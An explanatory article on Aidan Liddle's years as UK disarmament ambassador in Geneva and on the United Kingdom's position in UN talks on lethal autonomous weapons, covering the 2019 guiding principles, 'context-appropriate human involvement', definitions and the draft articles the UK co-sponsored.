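# Aidan Liddle and the United Kingdom's position on lethal autonomous weapons, 2018 to 2024

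## Aidan Liddle's role and the Geneva talks he joined

Aidan Liddle is a British diplomat who served from July 2018 to 2024 as the United Kingdom's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva for negotiating arms control treaties. His brief also covered separate UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In those talks the UK argued that people must stay involved in ways that suit the weapon and its use, that the existing law of armed conflict already covers such weapons, and that states did not need a new treaty. Many other governments wanted a treaty, as did the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of advocacy groups.

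Liddle came to the subject as a generalist. He read classics at Oxford, worked on the Nordic desk of the government's inward investment agency and joined the Foreign Office in 2003. His official biography, *Aidan Liddle*, lists work on consumer affairs at the UK mission to the EU in 2005, press and public affairs at the High Commission in Islamabad, several posts in London (including private secretary to the department's most senior official) and deputy head of the embassy in Stockholm. None of these job titles relates to weapons. The government appointed David Riley, another career diplomat, to the Geneva post in July 2024, according to Riley's official page, *David Riley OBE*. The government's website now lists Geneva among Liddle's previous roles and shows no later post.

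Autonomous weapons were a small part of the job. *UN General Assembly 74th session* (Liddle, 2019) sets out British disarmament policy as a whole. It covers Russian missiles, Syrian chemical weapons, North Korea, Iran and outer space, but does not mention autonomous weapons. Liddle published ten posts on his Foreign Office blog between December 2020 and August 2022. Several concern space, cluster munitions or the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none has autonomous weapons in its title.

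### How the talks work

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons informally in 2014. Their Review Conference meets about every five years and can set new mandates. In December 2016 it created a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work, as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records. Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations, most of them led by diplomats. States outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups may take part as observers.

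The expert group cannot make binding decisions, and its mandate was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that states left this phrase broad on purpose because they still disagreed about what the problem was after three years of informal talks. The group reports to the annual meeting of the treaty's members, which decides how many days the group will meet and what it will do next. Only the members, at an annual meeting or a Review Conference, could open negotiations on a legally binding instrument (a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it).

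At each of these stages a decision passes only if no member objects. This consensus rule favours governments content with existing law, which can block a treaty by withholding their agreement, over those that want one and have to win over every other member, including the states most invested in the technology. Liddle was frustrated by such blocking in 2019, when the UK, then president of the Conference on Disarmament, proposed a plan to move that body closer to negotiations. A small number of states blocked it, as he complained that October.

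The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, offers an alternative to the Geneva talks. It includes every UN member and decides by vote, so a few objectors cannot stop a resolution. A resolution does not bind states as a treaty does, but it can call for reports or set up new talks. The UK used this route for space, sponsoring a resolution on responsible behaviour that the General Assembly adopted in December 2020 and that takes up much of Liddle's blog. But it preferred Geneva for autonomous weapons. The Ministry of Defence (2021) called the expert group "the right forum" in a letter written weeks after the space resolution passed.

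An example makes the delegates' disagreement easier to understand. Suppose an army sends a drone to circle over a valley for two hours and strike any air-defence radar it detects. The commander has chosen the valley, the hours and the kind of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires the people who plan and order such an attack to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, so a civilian airport's radar is off limits even if its signal looks similar. They must not attack where they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, as they might if the radar stood beside a full school. They must also take precautions, such as picking an empty valley or keeping the means to call the drone back. Nobody in Geneva disputed these duties, but the delegates disagreed over whether a commander can fulfil them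 without knowing which radar the drone will hit or who will be near it, and over how much control the commander needs to do so.

States at the talks have never agreed on a legal definition of the weapons. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that by 2019 states generally accepted that selecting and engaging targets were the functions that mattered, and that autonomy comes in degrees, with no clear line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons. But at a late-night session that August, the Russian delegation annoyed others by insisting that autonomy was not a key characteristic of autonomous weapons.

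### Who speaks for the United Kingdom

An ambassador presents a position that ministers and their departments have decided. When Maiara Folly of the United Nations Association – UK (UNA-UK), a campaigning charity, wrote to the Defence Secretary about autonomous weapons in November 2020, the Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, an office in the Ministry of Defence, replied on the minister's behalf that UK policy had not changed. Ministers also answer questions from Members of Parliament, and UNA-UK's resource *UK Stop Killer Robots* collects and analyses the government's written replies.

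Defence staff also made up most of the UK delegation to the 2019 expert group, accounting for six of the ten people on the participants list (United Nations, 2019). Liddle was head of delegation, and his alternate was Lieutenant Colonel David Walker, from the Ministry of Defence centre that later answered Folly's letter. The other five defence delegates included a military lawyer and two scientific advisers. The remaining three delegates worked at the UK's disarmament mission in Geneva, among them Liddle's deputy, Simon Cleobury.

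Any of these people could speak, and the public lists of speakers seldom show who did. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, keeps the fullest lists. Its *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the British speakers only as "United Kingdom (Mr.)", which could mean any of the eight men among that year's ten British delegates.

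Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* also lists most British interventions only as "United Kingdom (Mr.)". All four British entries for 29 September read "(Ms.)", which rules Liddle out, and a man and a woman shared an entry on 4 August. The entries marked "(Mr.)" might be Liddle, a defence official, or Cleobury, who remained deputy until 2023 according to his Geneva Centre for Security Policy profile, *Mr Simon Cleobury*. The written lists can't settle which man spoke, but the UN's digital recordings may do so in particular cases.

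Liddle spoke at a meeting on the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 20 September 2021, and the printed text of his speech, *Statement by the United Kingdom* (Liddle, 2021), gives his name and title. The expert group on autonomous weapons opened its second session of the year four days later, but the British speaker there was recorded only as "Mr."

It is fair to credit or blame Liddle for what appears under his name and for leading the delegation in 2019. Interventions that don't name a speaker can be attributed only to the UK. Even his signed speeches state government policy. He may have helped to shape that policy in private, but these documents don't show how much.

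### The 11 guiding principles of 2019

Two of the texts under Liddle's name concern the main product of the talks in his first years, a list of 11 guiding principles. The expert group had agreed ten "possible" principles in 2018, about a month after he arrived. In 2019 it had seven official days, five in March and two in August, down from ten the year before. Liddle (2019), in *Disarmament blog*, complained mildly that this left the discussions "somewhat squeezed", although the chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, made up the difference with three days of informal sessions. The August meeting ran past three in the morning. By the end, delegates had agreed to drop the word "possible" and add an eleventh principle, on the interaction between people and machines.

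Under the first principle, international humanitarian law "continues to apply fully" to all weapons, including autonomous ones. The second is that humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". The new principle is that human–machine interaction at various stages of a weapon's life should ensure that its use complies with the law. Another restates the duty to review the legality of new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. There is also a warning against treating the technology as if it were a person. The rest concern the chain of command, safeguards against hacking and terrorist acquisition, risk assessment, the possible use of the technology to uphold the law, the protection of peaceful uses, and the CCW itself as "an appropriate framework" for the subject.

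Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision, went through the list line by line that November. His *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) is scathing about the first principle, arguing that no state had ever claimed that humanitarian law did not apply, so affirming it required no concession from anyone. Moyes also objected that the text ignores human rights law, which matters when police or soldiers use weapons outside armed conflict. He added that the line on weapons reviews merely repeated an existing obligation. Austria complained that each state conducts such reviews at its own discretion, so they do not add up to an international standard.

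Moyes was less critical of the warning about anthropomorphising, which is a better principle than it looks. The law requires the commander to judge whether civilian harm is proportionate, although opponents of autonomous weapons often object that a machine cannot make that judgement. The difficulty is that a commander might remain formally accountable for an attack whose course they could not reasonably foresee, because their superiors had authorised a weapon with too much freedom of action. Article 36 found nothing in the principles to address this problem, and suspected the UK and Australia of obscuring it with descriptions of their own procedures.

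The largest gap is in the new eleventh principle, which sets no minimum for human–machine interaction. It makes the "quality and extent" of that interaction depend on the operational context and the weapon's characteristics, which is close to what the UK argued. "Operational context" could mean the circumstances of a single strike or, as Article 36 pointed out, little more than the fact that a weapon will operate at sea. In the valley example, states could cite the principle to justify either requiring an operator to approve each radar or not requiring it.

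The principles also omit the term "human control". Accounts differ on the UK's part in the omission. In *While a few countries control the CCW* (2019), written for Reaching Critical Will hours after the August meeting closed, Ray Acheson named the UK, the United States, France and Russia as objecting to every reference to the term. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin attribute its removal from the group's report to American insistence, and say the UK was one of several states that offered other wordings "in the spirit of compromise". Both accounts may be true, since a delegation that dislikes a term has good reason to propose substitutes.

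In the blog post, dated 2 September 2019, Liddle called the extra principle and the plan to continue work until the 2021 Review Conference "important developments", which showed that "we are collectively making progress". Liddle also described the group as discussing how the existing legal framework might govern military uses of machine learning and "what more the international community should do to develop it". This wording is a little looser than the official line because it seems to leave room for new law, but a passing description of the group's agenda in an informal post is not enough to show that Liddle privately disagreed with the policy.

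Liddle made the formal statement in October, at the First Committee in New York. His speech, *UN General Assembly 74th Session, First Committee*, had three sentences on autonomous weapons and also covered the arms trade, landmines, cluster munitions and small arms. He called the CCW "a vital arms control instrument", welcomed the expert group's progress and the extension of its mandate, and looked forward to the "formal endorsement" of the guiding principles at the members' meeting that November. He did not mention human control or a treaty. At the same session, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also welcomed the principles but said that "more work remains to be done" to keep humans in control of force (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019).

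The November meeting adopted the principles by consensus, giving Liddle the endorsement he had sought. The Arms Control Association reported that states could not agree to start work on a legal instrument. The meeting gave the expert group ten more days of talks in 2020 and tentatively ten to twenty in 2021.

Campaigners saw this as the problem. In *Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, Mary Wareham had told delegates in March that guiding principles, declarations and codes of conduct "are not the answer", and that the talks risked becoming a way for military powers to placate the public while they went on developing the weapons. Acheson saw the August outcome as "two more years of talking" with no direction after that, and suggested that serious governments take the matter elsewhere, as others had done with landmines and cluster bombs. By Acheson's count, 29 states then supported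 a ban, and many more wanted new law of some kind. But the CCW requires unanimity, which was a long way off, so in fairness to the UK, a list of principles was about as much as the talks could have produced in 2019.

The UK wanted states to put the principles into practice, or "operationalise" them, by exchanging examples of good practice for each stage of a weapon's life, from development to use. The Ministry of Defence argued in its letter of January 2021 that this would give the group a clear framework, whereas a binding instrument might hamper technology that could help armies obey the law and so protect civilians. Moyes (2020), in *UK policy on autonomous weapons*, thought the British position offered something to build on, because British statements contained useful detail on human control even as the government rejected new rules. But sharing good practice is voluntary, and states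 had adopted the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so a government could sign up to all 11 without changing its weapons programmes.

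## What the UK meant by human control

The guiding principles of 2019 let the amount of human involvement vary with the context. British ministers came to describe their own policy in similar terms over the next five years, but they began with a simpler promise of human control. In November 2020 the head of the armed forces, General Sir Nick Carter, told Sky News that a future army of 120,000 might include 30,000 robots. In Article 36's *Letter to the UK government*, Maiara Folly and other campaigners asked the Defence Secretary how this fitted with military doctrine, under which the UK had no plans to build weapons that work "without human intervention in the weapon command and control chain". The Ministry of Defence replied in January 2021 that its weapons would always be under human control and that "no UK weapons systems will be capable of attacking targets without this".

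By November 2021 ministers were using different wording. In the House of Lords, one peer described hand-sized drones that could recognise a person's face and kill them, and asked whether a human should always make that decision. The defence minister answered that all weapons must comply with humanitarian law. Lord Lancaster asked where in the process a human would intervene, and she said that British forces "do not use systems that employ lethal force without context-appropriate human involvement". When another peer asked her to confirm that every decision to take a life would involve a person, she repeated the sentence. This was a weaker commitment than the one in the January letter, because it covered what the forces currently used and not what their weapons would be capable of. "Involvement" is also a broader term than "control", since it includes the work of an engineer who approved a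 weapon's software years before an attack.

The UK Ministry of Defence first publicly explained the phrase in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its June 2022 policy statement on military AI. The ministry required context-appropriate human involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. A person could supervise the weapon in real time, or people could set its operating limits beforehand. The ministry argued that real-time supervision would sometimes be a hindrance, such as when a ship has to shoot down hypersonic missiles faster than a sailor can react. It added that "more autonomous" did not necessarily mean "more capable", and that its default was to have people and machines work as a team.

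In 2024 the UK government's *Input to UN Secretary-General's Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* added that context-appropriate involvement "must result in meaningful human control", a phrase that came from the government's critics. The campaign group Article 36 had coined "meaningful human control over individual attacks", as Moyes (2016) recalled in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, and its *Killer Robots* (2013) proposed making such control an obligation in international law. Many governments took up the phrase, and according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, forty-two states advocated meaningful human control in a joint statement to the expert group in September 2025.

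The British version leaves out "individual attacks". It also requires control that is "sufficient to satisfy our policies, ethical principles and obligations under IHL" (international humanitarian law). IHL is an external standard, but the government writes its own policies and ethical principles. Liddle's name does not appear on any of these texts.

### Control across a weapon's life

The UK had set out the thinking behind "involvement" in two papers for the expert group. It submitted the first in August 2018, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists it as *Human Machine Touchpoints*. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates the second, *The human role in autonomous warfare*, to 18 November 2020. The UK said the second paper was not "a formal representation of UK policy". But the government twice referred readers to both papers in 2024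 for a description of its approach, so that caveat is now little reason to discount the paper.

A touchpoint is a moment at which people can shape what a weapon will do, and the UK argued that many of these occur before anyone fires it. The 2020 paper included a diagram of touchpoints, which two British defence scientists, Boardman and McNeish, reproduced in 2024 in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*. The diagram's inner band divides a weapon's life into six stages, the next gives examples of activities at each stage, and the outer band shows wider influences such as regulation and technical standards. Boardman and McNeish wrote as researchers, not for the ministry, but their account is consistent with the government's own statements and adds much of the detail.

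The process starts with the specification, in which officials and engineers decide which tasks go to the machine, which stay with people, and what the operator will be able to see and change. These choices are hard to undo. For example, an operator can't call off a strike if the specification left out a radio link. Engineers then test the weapon, and Boardman and McNeish want them to test whether a trained person can understand what it is doing in time to act.

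The weapons review comes next. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), a written answer to Parliament, the defence minister Baroness Goldie said that serving military lawyers carry out these reviews and that their findings inform the instructions for using each weapon. Operators and commanders then train on the weapon and learn its limits.

When commanders plan a mission, they choose the place, the time and the kinds of target, and may set conditions under which the weapon must abort. They authorise the launch under their rules of engagement. After launch, an operator may watch and intervene, or the weapon may operate within its preset limits. After the mission, the unit assesses what happened and reports any failures, and engineers may update the system. Boardman and McNeish add that the weapon may need testing again if its model is retrained or its operating environment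 changes.

It makes sense to count the early stages as part of human control, because an operator watching a screen may not understand why the system behaves as it does, and by then it is too late to redesign it. But the campaigners who wrote to the Defence Secretary in 2020 worried that the UK put too much weight on research and development and too little on "actual, specific battlefield decisions". Their concern was reasonable, because a test engineer in Britain can't know who will be driving down a particular road on the day of an attack. Good design can make a weapon more predictable, but someone still has to judge the risk to people on that road.

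So many people are involved with the weapon that it may be unclear who is accountable for a mistake. The UK government told the Secretary-General that accountability cannot pass to a machine, because the law places responsibility on states and individual people. A weapon has no legal duties, and no court can try or punish it, so blaming it would leave nobody accountable to the victims. In the government's view, the operators who employ the weapon and the commanders who direct the campaign are accountable for its effects. Developers must supply something that users can rely on, but the government did not want to shift the blame to them.

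The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2022) found no dispute that people must remain responsible, but noted that the policy debate had paid little attention to how to hold them responsible in practice. Boardman and McNeish describe a related danger, "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a person mainly to satisfy its policy, without giving them the time, knowledge or means to change the outcome. That person could be blamed for an attack they had no real power to stop.

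### A ship's gun and a searching munition

The 2024 submission lists contextual factors that should shape the type and timing of human involvement: what the weapon is for, its physical or digital surroundings, the threats it may face, "temporal factors", the risks in how the system behaves, the regulations that apply, "and so on". That February, the UK government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) had briefly suggested that, for example, a battle at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban environment would.

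A fuller, hypothetical comparison shows how the factors work. Suppose a warship has a gun that, in automatic mode, fires at anything within a few kilometres that approaches faster than a set speed, and an army has a munition that flies over 400 square kilometres of countryside for an hour and attacks whatever its sensors match to an armoured vehicle.

| Factor | Ship's gun | Searching munition |
|---|---|---|
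| Purpose | Stop missiles heading for the ship | Destroy armoured vehicles, usually with people inside |
| Environment | Open sea, with few civilians but some passing aircraft | Roads, farms and villages |
| Threats | Very fast, with a distinctive speed and course | Slower; crews may hide, retreat or surrender |
| Time | Seconds to react, but the crew can limit automatic mode to an attack | Often time to check a target, but an hour in which the scene can change |
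| Risks in behaviour | Mistaking an aircraft for a missile | Mistaking a bus or tractor for an armoured vehicle |
| Regulation | Weapons review, rules of engagement, civil air routes | Weapons review, rules of engagement, any local limits on strikes near homes |

Most of the factors favour autonomy for the ship. A sailor who had to approve each shot would be too slow, so the crew exercises control by setting the speed threshold, choosing when to use automatic mode and switching it off if an airliner comes near. The factors favour closer control for the munition, which could mean a smaller area, a shorter flight or an operator who looks at each vehicle before the strike.

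Supervision isn't always possible, though. The ICRC (2019), the Red Cross body that promotes humanitarian law, told the expert group that a supervisor needs awareness of the situation and enough time and a means to intervene. The sailor has a switch but little time to use it. The munition's operator may have enough time, but could lose awareness of the situation and the means to intervene if the enemy jams the radio link.

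The British standard's requirements are much less clear once that link fails. Boardman and McNeish note that control in advance may be the only feasible kind when communications fail. One commander might treat the jamming as part of the context and launch the munition with preset limits. Another might decide that an army shouldn't send such a weapon over villages if it can't supervise it. Both could say they were following the standard, because the government doesn't rank the factors and accepts preset limits as a form of control.

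The UK also hasn't said whether 400 square kilometres is too large an area, or whether an hour is too long. "Temporal factors" might refer to that hour or only to the seconds a sailor has to react. Humanitarian law would already forbid some of these attacks, so "context-appropriate" adds little in those cases.

### What counts as "fully autonomous"

The UK's strongest assurance in the 2024 submission is that it has no fully autonomous weapons, does not intend to develop them and believes no other state should. How much this rules out depends almost entirely on how such weapons are defined. The ministry's older definition covered only machines "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", none of which existed. Article 36's *Shifting definitions* (2018) recorded that definition and welcomed signs that officials were becoming more flexible. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine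 note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* objected that the definition made the promise nearly worthless because it left out weapons already close to production.

The government later dropped that test. In 2024 it defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "operate without context appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". The second half of this definition excludes very little, because the government states in the same document that human responsibility can't be removed whatever the level of autonomy. The UK's assurance that it won't have such weapons therefore depends on the first half. This makes the assurance close to circular, since the UK is promising not to have weapons with less human involvement than it considers appropriate.

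In December 2023, a House of Lords committee had proposed a firmer definition, under which a weapon is fully autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force and no operator has to step in again. The searching munition would clearly qualify, and a ship's gun in automatic mode might too. Watts told the committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that air defences have protected British forces within set control parameters for decades, so under this definition the UK might have to give up its claim to have no fully autonomous weapons or argue for an exception.

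As Article 36 (2023) pointed out, the UK had already supported a joint paper in Geneva, with the United States and four other countries, that used the same wording to describe autonomous weapons. But the UK government refused to adopt it as an official definition. It objected that a definition based on what a weapon can do might cover a system whose users never let it act autonomously. This concern is reasonable for a weapon with an automatic mode that its navy keeps switched off. The government also raised a more political objection, that campaigners and other states would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban.

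### The charge of vagueness

Members of the UK campaign against autonomous weapons had complained about the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" as soon as the 2022 policy appeared. In Article 36's *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, which UNA-UK also published, they welcomed the government's acceptance that some weapons would be unacceptable. But they said that the phrase "could mean almost anything" and that the military was in effect telling the public to "leave it to us".

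They pointed out that the ministry had not said how long a weapon may operate, how large an area it may cover or how well its users must understand its target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that triggers an attack. It also had not said whether a machine may fire automatically on people.

British diplomats had been more specific than this in Geneva. Moyes (2020), in *From “pink eyed terminators” to a clear-eyed response*, collected British statements to the talks and found that they described control in terms of target profiles, limits on duration and location, and the number of times a weapon may apply force. The government had therefore already set out most of the elements that campaigners wanted in its policy.

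The UK answered that military AI has too many uses for one fixed rule. In its 2022 policy, the Ministry of Defence warned that limits set early on could be "arbitrary, constraining and habitually out-dated". The Lords committee conceded that context-appropriate control is hard to define, and Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, found that a single formula for all weapons is either too permissive or too restrictive. The two weapons above support this. A rule requiring a person to approve every shot would leave the ship defenceless, while a rule accepting preset limits everywhere would allow the army to send the munition over a town.

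The critics weren't asking for a universal limit, though this argument against one is good. Moyes accepted that different contexts call for different constraints. The campaigners wanted the government to say what it would limit and how it would judge whether the limits were strict enough.

Boardman and McNeish show how that could work. They draw on a NATO research group that broke human control into six parts: freedom to choose, the ability to change what the system does, time to decide, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system and the ability to predict its behaviour. Each is a matter of degree. The group turned these into draft engineering requirements, such as giving a trained operator "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation and act. The square brackets mark a value that each project would have to work out and test. The draft requirements also include the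 ability to constrain a weapon's effects, such as by limiting time, area and permitted behaviour, which covers much of what the campaigners found missing.

Boardman and McNeish agree with the government that no single approach suits every application. But their method shows that a standard can depend on context and still require definite limits for each weapon. Choosing the values for those limits is the hard part, and a limit that engineers can measure may not keep civilians safe.

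The ministry may already set such limits in its classified instructions, and it has good reason not to tell an enemy exactly when a weapon will fire. It could still publish the kinds of limit it requires and how it chooses them. In September 2022, three months after the policy appeared, Baroness Goldie said in a written answer for the ministry that officials were still working on "further elaboration" of the concept. Liddle had left Geneva by November 2024, when the ministry issued a version of *JSP 936*, its directive on military AI. The directive told staff that practical advice on carrying out the policy was still to come.

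## Existing law and the texts the UK proposed to apply it

British ministers could leave so much to context because, in their view, international humanitarian law already set the outer limits on what a weapon may do. The UK government set out this view in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, and the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Humanitarian law governs every weapon that armed forces use in hostilities, whatever its technology, and it has no exemptions.
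2. States' legal reviews of new weapons should stop unlawful ones before they reach the troops.
3. Commanders, with legal advisers to consult, stay accountable for the weapons they use.
4. Autonomy therefore opens "no gap in the application of IHL", and states don't need new binding rules to control it.

The government also argued that autonomy could help armies obey the law by improving evidence and analysis and speeding up decisions. This is plausible for some weapons. A drone has no crew to protect, so it can wait for a clearer picture of a radar site when a frightened pilot might fire. But the government gave no trials or figures, and even if some autonomous weapons help armies obey the law, that is no reason to leave the others unregulated.

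In its 2023 statement to the expert group, *Application of International Humanitarian Law (IHL)*, the British delegation argued against banning the technology itself. The printed text does not name the speaker. The delegation accepted that states had banned blinding lasers because of their effect on people, but argued that AI is neither a type of weapon nor a type of effect. It also argued that rapid development would make a ban based on how people understood the technology in 2023 outdated.

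States have also banned a weapon because of what sets it off. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which the UK joined, bans mines that explode at the presence, proximity or contact of a person. Humanitarian law already applied to mines when governments negotiated the treaty, but they still chose to ban them.

The weak step in the British argument is inferring that existing law is enough for autonomous weapons because it applies to them. SIPRI (2021) reported that states and independent experts disagreed about how far the existing rules limit these weapons, and in particular how much human involvement the rules require. The UK accepted that states needed a clearer shared understanding of the law. In 2022 and 2023 it put its name to three texts that would spell out the law without changing it.

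### From a manual to draft articles

The UK alone sponsored the proposal for a manual. In its *Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) document* (official version dated 8 August 2022), it asked the expert group to produce an "authoritative and comprehensive statement" of how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, together with agreed good practice. The UK's models were the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations, the San Remo Manual on war at sea and the Montreux Document on private military companies, none of which binds states as a treaty does.

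The UK supplied an outline with eight headings that mostly follow a weapon's life from political direction to analysis after use. Under most of them it listed questions, such as what failure rate is acceptable in testing, when a commander might want to abort, and where human control must "be present or absent". Campaigners had accused the Ministry of Defence of leaving much the same questions open in its own policy that June. The manual would also have identified characteristics that make a weapon incompatible with the law, which could have given it some practical force. But where states couldn't agree, the UK was willing to set their different practices side by side. It suggested that volunteer sub-groups might draft the sections, or that a panel of perhaps 15 to 20 independent experts might advise.

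The second paper, *Principles and Good Practices on Emerging Technologies* (2022), has the same official date. Its six sponsors were Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the United States. It repeats the 11 guiding principles and much else that the group had already agreed. It also describes weapons that states must not design, which are those meant for attacks on civilians, those that would always cause excessive civilian harm, and those whose attacks would not be the responsibility of the human command. It then lists good practices, including realistic testing, controls that operators can readily understand and reports of possible violations. The sponsors proposed that states declare an intention to implement all this "as appropriate" and share their experience voluntarily, so the paper would have created no new duties.

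The same six governments submitted a version of the *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) dated 13 March 2023. UNODA lists Poland, which was not among them, as a sponsor of a later revision. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined by the time the sponsors resubmitted the text in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, and Czechia appears in its *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

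Under Article 7, the draft articles neither create a legal obligation nor permit anyone to depart from one, although they are set out like a treaty, with a preamble and seven articles, and often use the word "must". Under the articles, soldiers who rely on a machine to find or attack targets must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether their reliance is lawful may depend on how well the machine should perform, what alternatives they have and how urgent the situation is. Commanders should consider who will be in the area while the weapon operates, how many military targets it may find there and how well it recognises them. Precautions may include changing the place or time, warning civilians and monitoring the weapon.

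The sponsors also wrote the claim about better compliance into the article on precautions, under which commanders may need to consider using an autonomous weapon if it would endanger civilians less than the alternatives.

The British delegation told the expert group in 2023 that the joint proposal showed how much clarity states could gain by examining these weapons against the principles of humanitarian law. The delegation called this approach a "springboard" for expert groups and exchanges of good practice. Liddle was ambassador when the UK submitted each of the three texts, but none carries his name.

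### Judgement, reviews and ethics

Critics of the British argument often start with proportionality. In a November 2022 draft resolution, a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) accepted that a well-designed autonomous weapon might be able to tell military targets from civilian ones. But it argued that judgements about proportionality depend on values and on how one interprets the particular situation, "rather than numbers or technical indicators".

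In its outline for the manual, the United Kingdom wrote that proportionality calls for a "qualitative, subjective and strategic appreciation" of the military advantage and the likely impact, and that the person deciding on the attack must understand its context. The UK's position is that the commander makes this judgement before launch. Commanders have always had to judge artillery barrages in advance in the same way.

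A long autonomous flight makes the judgement harder. Suppose the commander expects the drone over the valley to find four radars, three on bare hillsides and one beside a school. The civilian harm from the whole flight might look acceptable when weighed against the destruction of four radars, but the strike beside the school might be unlawful if judged alone. Under the draft articles, the harm to be weighed is that expected from "the use of the weapon system", which seems to favour judging the flight as a whole. A careful commander would keep the drone away from the school, but only if they knew the fourth radar was there. Existing law may well have an answer to this case, but the draft articles don't give it.

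Outsiders can't check weapons reviews. Additional Protocol I requires its parties to conduct them but not to publish the results. The United States, a sponsor of the joint texts, has never joined the protocol, although it reviews weapons as national policy. *Principles and Good Practices*, which six states sponsored, left each state free to decide how to conduct its reviews and made the exchange of practices voluntary, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

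Software that changes after approval adds to the difficulty, because the weapon in the field may no longer be the one the lawyers examined. The UK's outline for the manual included the question of whether machine learning requires a fresh review and authorisation. The joint principles require a review when a modification significantly changes how forces use an existing weapon, but retraining might change which targets a system picks without changing its official use.

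The UK's remedy was for states to share good practice, and some have done so. In 2024, for instance, Australia gave the expert group a paper on its own expert meetings about the legal review of autonomous weapons. Such meetings can help a government that wants to do reviews properly, but they can't identify one that does them badly or not at all. A treaty would not guarantee honest reviews either, though it could at least require states to report on them.

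Good reviews and sound advance judgement would not satisfy people who object to machines killing at all. They object that a soldier could die in a lawful and accurate strike without any person having decided that this particular soldier should die. In its 2022 proposal, the United Kingdom suggested dealing with ethics at each stage of a weapon's life, so that it did not become "an intangible catch-all". This makes sense for the UK's own examples, concerns about research methods and command accountability, but better practice at any stage of development would not satisfy someone who thinks that no machine should select a human target.

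The outline included a long-standing provision that such critics could use, the Martens Clause, under which the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" protect people in cases that treaties don't cover. The UK also wrote that the principle of humanity requires judgement and understanding of human suffering. It didn't conclude that machines must not kill people, and existing law gives no agreed answer on whether they may. Opponents of the weapons therefore want states to write an answer into law.

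### Two tiers and a drone that attacks people

Most proposals on autonomous weapons use a two-tier approach, which prohibits some of these weapons and regulates the rest. Governments that disagree on most other questions can accept this structure because it leaves open which weapons are prohibited.

The UK and its co-sponsors would prohibit only weapons that existing law already rules out. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies* (2023), compiled by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, includes a 2022 paper by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. Those governments wanted to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate others. Campaigners would go further and prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

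The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also supports that prohibition. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning the development and use of LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. This wording closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty. The ICRC would also limit the remaining weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus that carries troops for a day can be a lawful target, but it may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time an autonomous weapon finds it.

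A small drone might circle over a front line and attack anyone who matches a sensor profile, such as an upright figure carrying something long and thin. If its designers intended it for use against enemy soldiers, and a commander launched it and accepted responsibility, those facts alone would not put it in the draft articles' prohibited tier. It would belong there if its effects could not be anticipated and controlled as the law requires, which depends on testing and the circumstances of use.

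Under the draft articles, the commander would have to intend to strike combatants, and the drone would need "adequate reliability" where it is operating. Assuming the drone worked as expected, the articles would allow its use over a trench line that civilians left months ago, where nearly everyone who matches the profile may be a soldier. They would rule out using the same drone over a village at harvest time, where it might mostly find farmers with hoes.

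The law forbids attacks on any soldiers in the trench who are wounded or trying to surrender. The British outline for the manual mentioned such people, but the seven draft articles don't. The general duty to follow humanitarian law would still cover them. A commander would need to know whether the drone can recognise a soldier who has raised a hand or dropped his rifle, and the draft articles set no test for this.

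The ICRC's wording would prohibit the drone in both places, however much it was tested. That rule is much simpler, but the army could still shell the trench, possibly killing more people with less discrimination. The ICRC replied that it could hardly imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk of violations. It also warned that armed groups might acquire or modify the weapons, and that police might adopt them, although the law permits police to use force only as a last resort.

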